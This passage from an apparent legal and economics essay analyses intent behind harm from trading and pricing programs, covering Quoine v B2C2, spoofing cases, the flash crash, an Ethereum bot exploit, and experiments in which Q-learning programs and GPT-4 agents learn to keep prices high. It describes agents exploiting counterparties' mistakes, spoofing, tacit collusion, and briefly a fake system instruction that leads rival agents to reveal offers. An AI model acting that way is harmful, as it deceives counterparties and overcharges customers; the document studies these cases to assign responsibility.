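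Kapoor's first two points were consistent with either explanation. B2C2 did limit how much ether it could sell, which is what a trader worried about ether would do, and a price that exchanges will accept is as useful to a cautious trader as to a predatory one. The date could have been far more damaging, because if Boonen had noticed the fault and adjusted his program to profit from it, he would have intended the harm. But B2C2's expert found from the trading data that the program was quoting at the same rate before and after 13 April. Kapoor, who had not seen the changed settings, conceded that he could not be certain. The judge, Simon Thorley, accepted that the change was routine and that Boonen had not noticed the fault in what was a small market for him. He found Boonen's choice of price opportunistic but "in no respect sinister".

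On those findings the harm was accidental, because it began with a fault that served no one's goal, and restoring the price feed would have ended it. If Boonen had chosen the price to catch mistaken buyers, the same trades would have been intended harm, and the exchange's records would have looked identical. The evidence that distinguished accident from intent came from the history of B2C2's code and two days of questioning Boonen, who wrote it.

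### What it means to know of a mistake

Quoine's main defence was that the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 could not hold them to it. People are usually bound by a bad bargain even if they entered it by mistake. The doctrine of unilateral mistake is an exception, for cases where only one side is mistaken and the other side knows. In Singapore it has two forms:

- **At common law**, the contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew. Shutting one's eyes to the obvious counts as knowing.
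- **In equity**, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably.

A Singapore court had earlier applied the doctrine in a more ordinary case. A seller's website mistakenly offered a 3,854-dollar laser printer for 66 dollars. Buyers who had ordered hundreds of them knew the price was wrong, so the seller did not have to deliver.

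In Quoine's case, no person on either side knew about the trades until they were over. B2C2 argued that only knowledge at the moment of contracting counts, but on that view a company that trades by program could never know of a mistake. Quoine asked the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor that night, where nobody would have agreed to pay ten bitcoin. The Singapore International Commercial Court rejected both approaches. Thorley reasoned that B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and that it did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. He compared it to a kitchen blender, which has no purpose beyond that of the cook who switches it on. Unlike a cook, who is there when the blender runs, a programmer makes the relevant choices in advance, so Thorley looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the code.

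### The majority on appeal

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the result on the contract by four judges to one. By then two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had objected that the rule unreasonably expected a programmer to foresee a future mistake. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, replied that the programmer need not foresee the details. The court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that.

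The majority also extended the period in which knowledge counts, so that it runs from the writing of the program until the contract is made. The knowledge of the person running the program counts as well as the programmer's. A trader who writes innocent code, later learns of another firm's fault and leaves the program running to profit from it therefore has the relevant knowledge.

The majority found that Boonen had not foreseen what it called a "perfect storm", the chain of events from the failed market-making program to the forced purchases. At 6.15 the next morning he had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email showed only what he knew afterwards, and that someone who had planned to exploit such a breakdown would not have reacted that way.

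The majority also disagreed with Thorley about whether there had been a relevant mistake. The exchange had placed orders to buy ether at the best available price, and it bought at that price. Pulsar wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that was a mistake about the circumstances of the deal, not its terms. The majority relied on an 1871 English case about a sale of oats. Under that case, a buyer who wrongly believes that the oats are old must still take them if the contract does not promise old oats, even if the seller knows what he believes.

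The majority's reasoning rested on its view of what the parties had agreed to. They had chosen to let programs make their contracts, at prices they would learn only later, and had not bargained for a right to review the results. In the majority's view, a court that later asked whether a price was reasonable would be giving them that right. Quoine therefore remained liable for breach of contract. Thorley had refused to order Quoine to hand over the coins because the price of bitcoin had risen so much by the time of the trial, which left B2C2 with a claim for damages.

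### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed that the common-law form of the doctrine did not apply, because the programs had done what their authors wrote them to do. But he would have set the trades aside in equity. His main objection was that the majority's test leaves out the circumstances of the actual deal, which are usually central to a case about mistake. If a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer who knows the market sees the slip at once. The majority's test depends instead on whether the programmer believed, long before the deal, that a trade at that price could never have an innocent explanation. A programmer can nearly always imagine such an explanation. Boonen imagined an event so unusual that he called it "unfathomable", and no such event had happened.

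Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what happened that night. He concluded that the only possible explanation was a major breakdown, as Boonen himself had said in his email. Boonen was connected to 15 exchanges and could have checked within a second that the price of ether had not soared. Quoine had been careless, but Mance pointed out that most mistakes involve some carelessness, and that a mouse could have caused the same trades by eating through a cable.

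On facts this extreme, Mance's result seems fairer. B2C2 would have lost only a windfall that its own director immediately attributed to a breakdown. His test is harder to apply to less extreme prices. The exchange also filled offers at between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin that evening. A reasonable trader would probably call 0.05 a poor price and 1, which is 25 times the usual rate, the result of a breakdown, but would have trouble drawing a line between them. Undoing a trade can also hurt someone who has already relied on it. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance noted that B2C2 did not argue against reversal on this ground, but another trader might.

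### A learning agent with no such rule

Suppose the factory's purchasing agent in the pump example adds a zero by mistake and offers $5,000,000 for a batch that normally costs $500,000. The supplier's sales agent accepts within a second. Nobody told it to look for such errors. Its manager asked for better margins, and over thousands of deals the agent learned that it could profit by accepting strange bids before the buyer could correct them.

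If a court read the majority's test literally, it would probably uphold this contract. The developer trained a general model and had never heard of either company, and the manager had never thought about mistaken bids. Neither knew that the agent would exploit such bids. A competitor that coded the same behaviour as a rule would be in a much weaker position, because the rule would be evidence of what its programmer had in mind. Companies would then have a reason to let their agents learn to exploit mistakes, and to avoid finding out whether the agents have done so.

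Neither judgment requires a court to go that far. Both confine the rule to deterministic programs, and Thorley expressly left open the case of an artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own". But determinism may be the wrong place to draw the line. Boonen's state of mind mattered because he had picked the number ten. If someone ran a trained model with all randomness removed, it would always give the same answer to the same bid, yet nobody would have chosen that answer.

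The majority's longer period would catch a supplier whose manager sees the agent accepting obvious errors and leaves it running, and perhaps one whose manager deliberately avoids reading the transcripts after a complaint. But a supplier whose manager honestly suspects nothing would still keep the money.

A court could also treat what the agent detected as something the supplier knew, much as it might with a human salesperson. Quoine had argued that trading programs should count as their owners' legal agents, and Thorley declined to decide the point. The sales agent would also accept five million dollars from a buyer who meant to offer it, so accepting the bid isn't evidence that it detected a mistake. Stronger evidence would be that the agent normally asked buyers to confirm the price and skipped that step only when a bid was far too high. An investigator could test for this by rerunning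 the agent with a range of bids.

Under Mance's test, the factory could cancel the deal whether the agent's behaviour was learned, programmed or accidental, because any pump trader who saw a bid of ten times the normal price would recognise an error. The test would not help the factory that paid 600,000 dollars after hearing of a false shortage, because a price 20 per cent above normal doesn't look like a breakdown. That factory's complaint is that the supplier's agent deceived it, which is a different claim from mistake. Cancelling a deal may also recover little, because an agent can sell on what it has gained within seconds, before a person looks, and equity protects outsiders who buy in good faith.

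The Court of Appeal's majority thought existing law could cope with trading programs and left any fundamental redesign to the legislature. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, cites the case on mistakes between two parties' systems but describes the law on contracts formed between agents as "not settled". It suggests that agreements can combine a broad duty in ordinary language, such as acting "as a good agent", with a fixed rule in code. In its example, an agent that buys cinema tickets must check in for instructions five times in every 24 hours, and buys none if nobody answers.

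Quoine chose a simpler remedy in September 2017, five months after the trades, by adding a clause to its terms letting it reverse trades at abnormal prices. Such a clause can also work for a learning agent, because it depends on the price and not on what anyone knew. For the pump sale, the two companies could agree that any price more than twice the last one needs a person's approval. Someone at the factory would then have to review the five-million-dollar bid and could notice the extra zero.

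## Trading programs built to exploit other programs

B2C2 won in Singapore because the judges accepted that its programmer had not set a trap. Some traders do build programs to mislead other programs, and American prosecutors have taken several people to court over it. In those cases, the design of a program was good evidence of what the person who ordered it wanted, but much weaker evidence of what anyone else knew.

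### Orders placed to be cancelled

Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that other traders react to supply or demand that isn't there. In 2010 Congress made it a crime on US futures exchanges, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), an appeal judgment, gives the example of a trader who wants to buy corn futures at $3.00 a bushel when the price is $3.05. He places a small order to buy at $3.00, then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their own prices, until one of them sells to him at $3.00. Within milliseconds he cancels the large orders, which he never wanted anyone to accept because he would have had to sell a lot of corn too cheaply. He then runs the scheme in reverse to sell what he has bought.

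Programs are good targets for this because many of them set their prices based on other traders' orders and react before a person could wonder whether the orders are serious.

### Coscia's decoys

Michael Coscia traded this way for about ten weeks in 2011, using two programs he had commissioned. In one round in copper futures, he offered to sell five contracts at a price above the market, then placed large buy orders at three rising prices just below his offer. Someone bought the five contracts. He then bid for five contracts one tick (the smallest possible price change) lower and placed orders to sell 184. Someone sold him the five, and his program cancelled the rest. The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned one tick on each of five contracts. Over the ten weeks, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and made Coscia $1.4 million. A witness from Citadel, a trading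 firm, said the firm had lost $480 in 400 milliseconds of trading with him.

Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, told the jury that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park understood that Coscia wanted to "get a reaction from the other algorithms". The programs canceled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as another trader had accepted part of a large order or the small orders had been completely filled.

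The trading records matched that design. On both exchanges Coscia used, other traders accepted a fair share of his small orders and almost none of his large ones.

| Exchange | Small orders filled | Large orders filled |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |

John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia was the only trader his staff had looked at in that period who had two order sizes and two very different cancellation rates.

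Coscia replied that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders, so nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs. The cancellation rate alone would have proved little, because a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell has to withdraw its offers whenever the market moves, and it may cancel dozens before one trades. But such a firm still wants its offers to be accepted. Coscia's program was designed to withdraw an order as soon as another trader started to accept it, so he can hardly have placed that order in the hope of trading.

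The court therefore looked at what Coscia intended when he placed each order. Ordinary traders also attach conditions to their orders. A stop-loss order sells a security once its price reaches a certain level, and a fill-or-kill order lapses unless it is filled completely at once. Traders who place these orders want them filled if the conditions are met, whereas Coscia did not want his large orders filled under any conditions. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal test, he intended the price movement but not the large trades, because he would not have needed the large orders if the price had been going to move anyway.

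Each cancellation rule could have an innocent purpose. A cautious trader might withdraw a large order after a partial fill to limit the risk. When the futures regulator asked Coscia why the small orders had no such rule, he said, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said there was obviously less risk in the small orders. That is true, but it doesn't explain why he kept placing large orders, sometimes worth up to $50 million, if he did not want to bear the risk of a trade. It also doesn't explain why only 0.57 per cent of those large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of other high-frequency traders' large orders. Ripple acknowledged that no single piece of this evidence necessarily established spoofing and relied on all of it together.

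Coscia also argued that his orders were real. Anyone could have accepted them while they stood, and in thousands of cases someone did. The court answered that he "confuses illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". A jury had convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and the appeal court upheld both convictions and his three-year prison sentence. Regulators still bring such cases. Mondo Visione's *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader And Illinois Company To Pay $200,000 For Spoofing* (2025) reports a settlement over orders from 2022.

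### The programmer behind a spoofer's software

Prosecutors failed with similar evidence against Jitesh Thakkar, who supplied the software but did not trade with it. In 2018 they charged Thakkar, the founder of the Illinois software firm Edge Financial Technologies, with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*. His firm had built a custom program for Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. Sarao had pleaded guilty by the time of the trial and, according to Bloomberg Law, testified at it.

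The program had a "back-of-the-book" function that kept Sarao's large orders at the back of the queue. When several traders offer the same price, the exchange generally fills the earliest order first, so the order at the back is the least likely to trade, though everyone can still see it. The function thus did much the same job as Coscia's cancellation rules, and an expert reading the code could reasonably have guessed its purpose.

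However, Sarao had supplied the specification. According to *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago*, a commentary by the law firm Perkins Coie, Thakkar said that he was not a trader, had never met Sarao in person and had passed the specification to his employees, who wrote the software. Sarao had told him only that he planned to keep his orders at the back of the book. Edge earned $24,000 for the work and no share of the millions Sarao made. The defence also argued that the program had legitimate uses, such as creating order types that some exchanges did not offer.

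According to a complaint by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American futures regulator, Thakkar had more than eighteen years' experience in trading software. He also sat on the regulator's subcommittee on high-frequency trading from 2012 to 2014 (CFTC, 2018). He very probably knew what spoofing was, but the jury had to decide whether he knew that this customer would do it, which Perkins Coie describes as the central issue in the case.

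The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy partway through the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement between him and Sarao. The jury split ten to two in his favour on the other two counts, and the government abandoned the case in April 2019, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019). Rosen (2020) reports that the regulator agreed to drop its civil charges against Thakkar permanently, while his firm would pay $72,600. The firm also consented to an order finding that it had aided and abetted spoofing, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020).

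The two cases differed mostly in the conversations about the code. Park could repeat what Coscia had said he wanted, but prosecutors could not show that Sarao and Thakkar had a similar understanding. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model is further removed from its customers' plans than Thakkar was from Sarao's, because it doesn't write a custom function for each customer.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

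Thakkar's work for Sarao came after the event for which Sarao is best known. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500.

The futures regulator and its counterpart for shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint report that September. Its account begins with a large automated sale. At 2.32 pm in New York, a mutual-fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against falling share prices. The program aimed to supply 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that size had taken the company more than five hours. The sale cannot be the whole explanation, because the program had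 sold only about 35,000 contracts when the price reached its lowest point, and it sold the rest while the market was recovering.

The report also contains evidence of feedback among fast traders. These firms bought some of the fund's contracts and then tried to sell them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds just before the low they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster because it sold in proportion to volume. The loop resembles the one between the two booksellers' programs, with volume in place of price. An automatic five-second halt at the exchange stopped the fall even though the fund kept selling afterwards, which is hard to explain if the sale alone was driving the price down. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, who studied the exchange's records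 of individual accounts, concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse.

The futures regulator did not sue Sarao until April 2015. The case ended with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). The regulator alleged that on the day of the crash, Sarao used an earlier program than Thakkar's to keep sell orders worth close to $200 million in the market for more than two hours. It said that these orders contributed to an imbalance between sellers and buyers, and that this imbalance was one of the conditions for the crash.

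Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin disputed Sarao's share in the crash. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, they examined the complete list of orders millisecond by millisecond and judged it "highly unlikely" that his orders had caused the crash, or that he could have foreseen it. They found the data consistent with the fund's sale having caused the crash in an already nervous market, and built a simulation in which such a sale could produce one. It also counts in Sarao's favor that he switched his program off at about 2.40 pm, just before the steepest part of the fall, and that he had spoofed on other days without any crash. But traders who saw his orders earlier in the afternoon may have withdrawn bids that the fund's program would later have needed. The popular story that one man crashed the market from his home in London is probably wrong, but most of these objections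 don't refute the regulator's more modest claim that he helped to create one of the conditions for the crash.

All three explanations can be true together, but they involve different states of mind. The fund wanted to protect its clients' money, and the fast traders wanted to avoid holding too many contracts. If their programs together drove the price down, the harm was emergent. Sarao wanted to move the price, so he intended to distort the market, but he could profit from small movements and did not need a crash. A finding that he spoofed would therefore not settle whether he intended the losses other people suffered at 2.45.

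### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

Coscia and Sarao traded on regulated exchanges. A more recent prosecution concerned trading on Ethereum, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions, where no statute or exchange rule prohibited the conduct by name. Traders there can often see other people's orders before they become final, and some use "sandwich bots" to exploit this. When a sandwich bot detects a pending purchase, it buys the same cryptocurrency first, lets the purchase push the price up and then sells. The customer pays more as a result, and the bot's operator keeps the difference.

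In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, set out to beat these bots. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how they placed eight transactions as bait, and the bots arranged trades around them. On Ethereum, validators check new transactions and add them to the ledger. A flaw in the software that passes proposed trades to validators let the brothers see the bots' trades early and substitute their own. The bots' operators lost about $25 million in about 12 seconds. In one example from the trial, a bot exchanged $2.3 million of one cryptocurrency for $8.25 worth of another.

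Nobody seriously disputed that the brothers meant to take the money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* alleges that they planned for months and studied how their victims traded. The main charge was wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money through a material false statement, and the two sides disagreed about whether there had been such a scheme.

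Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* quotes both sides. The prosecution said the brothers had obtained the trades under false pretences by "holding themselves out as an honest validator", and compared them to someone who walks into a casino with a device for gaming the system. The defence called the claim of false pretences nonsensical, arguing that a validator is code that anyone can read and that code cannot pose as honest or dishonest. It compared the scheme to stealing a base in baseball, which the rules allow. Law360's *USA v. PERAIRE-BUENO* reports that defence lawyers had already argued before the trial that such trades could not be misrepresentations and that the charges were "far removed from the heartland of wire fraud".

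The argument that code cannot pose as anything would also apply to Coscia, yet he deceived people through orders that were only messages from one program to others. The defence made a stronger point by asking what false statement the brothers had made and who had acted on it.

The lawyers also disagreed about the mental state the crime required. According to DL News, prosecutors said that the brothers could be guilty "even if they didn't know" their actions were illegal. Someone can intend to deceive without knowing that the law forbids it, but the jurors still struggled with the case. They told the judge that half of them had broken down in tears, Insurance Journal (2025) reports, and she declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. One juror said afterwards that the case "was just too complicated".

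The defence then asked the judge, Jessica Clarke, to acquit the brothers herself. DeFi Education Fund (2025), a brief from a cryptocurrency advocacy group, supported the request that December. Clarke granted it on every charge on 16 November 2026, and there will be no retrial. She had to decide whether the evidence, read in the way most favourable to the prosecution, could support a conviction. The message that gave the brothers access to the bots' trades contained false data, but the program that received it never checked that data and would have released the trades anyway. The falsehood therefore "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", as Chowdhary quotes her, and a false statement that has no such effect cannot be the basis of wire fraud. The money-laundering charge depended on the fraud, so it failed too.

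Clarke also described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The bait transactions somewhat resemble Coscia's decoys, since both drew in other people's programs. But Clarke found no misrepresentation in them and noted that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against such conduct, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She said she was not deciding whether the conduct was right or moral, or whether it broke some other law. The brothers still intended the harm, but the prosecution had charged a crime that requires a particular kind of lie and could not prove one.

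On this reasoning, a person could still defraud a program if the false message changed what the program did. Coscia's orders led other algorithms to move their prices. In the negotiation contest described earlier, a fake system instruction led opposing agents to reveal their best offers, so that instruction would probably pass this part of the test too. Awkwardly, the rule gives a company a better claim of fraud if its agent checks a message and falls for a clever forgery than if its agent checks nothing.

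### Working back from a program to a person

Park's testimony was valuable because it tied particular rules in the program to a purpose. The order records made his account much harder to dispute, since they came from the exchanges and showed the program doing what he said Coscia had asked for. If a programmer is unavailable or unwilling to talk, design documents or messages between the trader and the programmer could also show what the rules were for.

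Investigators who have the program but no documents can test it. Quoine's expert simulated an empty market to see what B2C2's software would offer. Even without Park's testimony, a similar test of Coscia's software would have shown that it cancelled its large orders as soon as someone accepted part of one. The test could not have shown who asked for that behaviour or who understood it, which were the facts prosecutors lacked against Thakkar.

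Online searches are harder to weigh. The Department of Justice said that the Peraire-Bueno brothers had searched for how to carry out the scheme and hide their part in it, exchanges with few identity checks, extradition procedures, the crimes they were later charged with, and lawyers with experience of cryptocurrency cases. A person who believes a trade is lawful might well consult a lawyer before taking $25 million from professional traders. The searches about hiding their involvement are more damaging, as are the shell companies that the department says they set up, though the brothers said that they had moved some of the money to pay tax. All of this was evidence of their state of mind, so it could not establish the missing misrepresentation.

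If a trading agent learned to spoof after its manager asked only for profit, the firm's files would contain no cancellation rules or request for decoy orders. Rerunning the agent in a simulated market where other traders ignore large orders could still show whether it places such orders to make other traders react.

Even a clear result would not by itself make anyone at the firm guilty of spoofing, because the American offence requires a person who intends to cancel the orders. But the firm would have a record of every order. A manager who saw a gap in that record like the one between Coscia's small and large orders, and understood the reason for it, could no longer claim ignorance.

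## Experiments in which pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

Coscia had to tell a programmer that he wanted decoys, but a firm that wants higher prices may not need to be so specific. Competing pricing programs can learn to keep prices high when their owners ask only for profit. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Customers pay more, as they would under a cartel, but the firms' files contain no order or deal that explains it. In a laboratory, researchers know exactly what instructions the programs had and can interfere with a program to find out what keeps the price high.

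### Two programs and fifteen prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. It places two pricing programs in a simulated market, each selling one product that costs 1 dollar to make. In every round, the programs simultaneously choose one price each from 15 options. Before choosing, each program receives only the two prices from the previous round, and afterwards it receives its own profit. The programs start with no information about how customers behave and cannot send each other messages.

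They learn by a simple method of trial and error called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of last-round prices and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge now. Every cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this round's profit + δ × best estimate in the next row)

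Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ sets how much the next round counts compared with this one. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

A program normally charges the price with the highest estimate in the current row. Sometimes it charges a random price instead, because it has to try the other prices to estimate what they earn. At first it always chooses at random, and after 500,000 rounds it still does so about one time in seven. A session ends when the price with the highest estimate has stayed the same in every row, for both programs, for 100,000 rounds.

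The update rule can lead a program to stop undercutting its rival. Undercutting wins customers in that round, but it also moves both programs to a new row, where the rival's table may select a low price. The program's estimate for undercutting includes the poor profits that follow, so it falls. If the rival's estimate falls too, both programs stay at the high price. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that the programs can't learn this while they are choosing prices at random, because a rival that prices at random cannot punish undercutting.

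Calvano and colleagues express the result as a profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means that the firms earn as much as a monopolist who owned both. With 100 potential customers, competing firms would each charge about 1.47 dollars and earn 22.29 dollars a round. The monopolist would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 on each product. If both programs settle at 1.78, each earns about 32.30, and the gain is (32.30 − 22.29)/(33.75 − 22.29), or 0.87.

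The average over 1,000 sessions was 0.85. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how long they experimented. It was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Unequal costs and random changes in demand lowered it, but not to zero.

### Forcing one program to cut its price

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues waited for prices to settle, then forced one program to cut its price for one round. They chose the cut that would earn the most in that round, and afterwards both programs went back to following their tables.

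In the example above, a program that cuts its price from 1.78 to about 1.62 raises its profit for that round from 32.3 to 35.5 dollars. In the next round, the rival's price typically dropped to about 1.54. If both programs charge that, each earns 25.0 dollars. Compared with the profit before the cut, the program gains 3.2 dollars in the first round and loses 7.3 in the second, with further losses until prices recover. Recovery usually took five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

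The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting and then forgive it. They also cited what happened after a small forced cut, when both programs went even lower in the next round before raising their prices again. A system merely drifting back to its usual state would probably move towards the old price at once, whereas a punishment could well push prices down first.

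The researchers also tested whether prices stayed high when punishment could not work. When they lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the profit gain fell to 0.16. Most of that gain could come from rounding, because the programs had only 15 prices to choose from. Programs with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains.

### Punishment or too little experimenting

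A program may also keep its price high because it stopped experimenting before it found a better one. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that this can happen with programs that ignore the future. Prices fell to the competitive level once the programs could also update their estimates for prices they had not charged. The threat of punishment could not have kept these programs' prices high, so the finding does not settle what happened in the 2020 experiment. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs which explore at random, as theirs did, learn genuine collusion.

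Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested that claim on 1,024 pairs of trained programs with learning switched off. They reproduced the original result. When they forced one program to cut its price, the rival's price also fell in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut lost money in 92 per cent of them. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. A rival whose strategy is to keep prices high would have no reason to respond with a cut, but in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, as it had after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found the same reaction. A rule that punishes any departure from the usual price would also produce it, so this test alone is not decisive.

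Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's calculation of the most profitable way to cheat is more telling. Against each partner's fixed table, the best plan raised long-run profit by 17.5 per cent on average, so the forced cut had tested only one rather clumsy way of cheating. Calvano and colleagues had found that their programs were giving up only about 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that figure as the gain from changing price once, whereas the better plans may involve repeated deviations. When they trained five pairs for as long as the original experiment had, the possible gain shrank to 10.4 per cent but did not disappear.

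They also matched each program with an opponent that began at a high price and would switch permanently to the competitive price if undercut. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs undercut it, whereas a program that had learned to avoid retaliation in general would have held its price.

Several observations could separate the two explanations:

| Observation | If programs learned to punish and to avoid punishment | If they experimented too little |
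|---|---|---|
| Researchers calculate the best plan for cheating | It loses money | It makes money |
| Programs also learn about prices they did not charge | Prices stay high | Prices fall |
| Programs lose their memory of past prices | Prices fall | Prices may stay high |
| A new opponent punishes undercutting | The program keeps its price high | The program undercuts |

The result for programs without memory supports punishment as the explanation for high prices, but the results on the best plan for cheating and the new opponent suggest that the programs experimented poorly. Probably the rival's reactions discouraged simple undercutting during training, and the programs then stopped experimenting before they found anything cleverer. Better algorithms may not have this weakness. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced programs sometimes reach high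 prices much faster, with strategies that are best responses to each other.

Under either explanation the harm is emergent, because nobody aimed for the high price. The explanations differ on agent-level intention. A program that keeps its price high to avoid a price war chooses that price for its effect, whereas a program that never discovered how to undercut does not.

The distinction also affects what a regulator could do. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training sessions, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Making one firm replace its program might therefore bring prices down, but perhaps not for long. In the 2020 experiment, programs that could keep learning with a new partner recovered much of their lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time.

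### German petrol stations

These programs learn far too slowly for most shops. At one price change an hour, a million rounds would take 114 years, although a firm could do some of the training in a simulation. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also says there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. Evidence from a real market is therefore important, and the main study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), which looks at petrol in Germany.

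Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, cite trade publications reporting that pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices that software would be likely to cause. They treated stations with such changes as adopters. Most of the changes came around the time the software became widely available, which is some evidence that the method was detecting software.

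Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead. A station might buy software because its local market is changing, and the same change might raise its margin, the difference between its price and its costs. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions made at each brand's headquarters, which make the brand's stations more likely to adopt but should have little to do with conditions in any one local market.

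In the 2020 working paper by Assad and her co-authors, adopting the software raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted it, and rose by 28 per cent when both did. These results suggest that the software weakened competition. If it had only been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations with no competitor should have gained as well.

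The inference about who used software remains a weak point. If two station owners began to follow each other's prices closely by hand, the method might class both as adopters, and the study would then attribute the owners' own behavior to software. Random misclassification would more often hide an effect than create one, but this kind of error could exaggerate it.

Even a perfect list of adopters would not explain why margins were higher. Two programs could have learned to avoid undercutting each other, or managers could have chosen settings that made the software match a rival's price. The harm would be emergent in the first case and might be intended in the second, depending on what the managers wanted. An investigator would need the software, its settings and the managers' messages to tell which had happened.

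### Prompts that change the price

A firm that uses a language model can skip the long training period, because it can give the model its sales figures and ask for a price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 rounds, an agent received its costs, its recent sales and profits, and both firms' recent prices. It could leave notes for its next turn but could not contact its rival. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

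The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47 dollars. Prices averaged 1.69 dollars under the second version and were substantially higher under the first, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge.

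The agents with the first prompt understood how demand works. When the researchers asked whether a lower price would usually sell more, agents with either prompt said yes in 20 out of 20 trials. The wording apparently changed what the agents paid attention to. A third prompt, which told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, left prices almost unchanged and made the agents write about price wars more often, although it might have been expected to encourage undercutting.

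Fish and colleagues then tested whether writing about price wars in an agent's plan affected its prices. They returned to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set its price again. The price rose by 0.039 dollars on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038 dollars. The researchers had also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone could hardly explain why the two kinds of sentence moved the price in opposite directions.

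The inserted sentences show that such a plan can change the price. They are weaker evidence of why prices were high in the original runs, since a single planted sentence can change a language model's behavior. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, although nearly all of those were about avoiding one. A direct test would change the market instead, for example by guaranteeing that the rival will keep its price whatever happens. If the agent then undercuts the rival, fear of a price war becomes a much better explanation for why it had kept its own price high.

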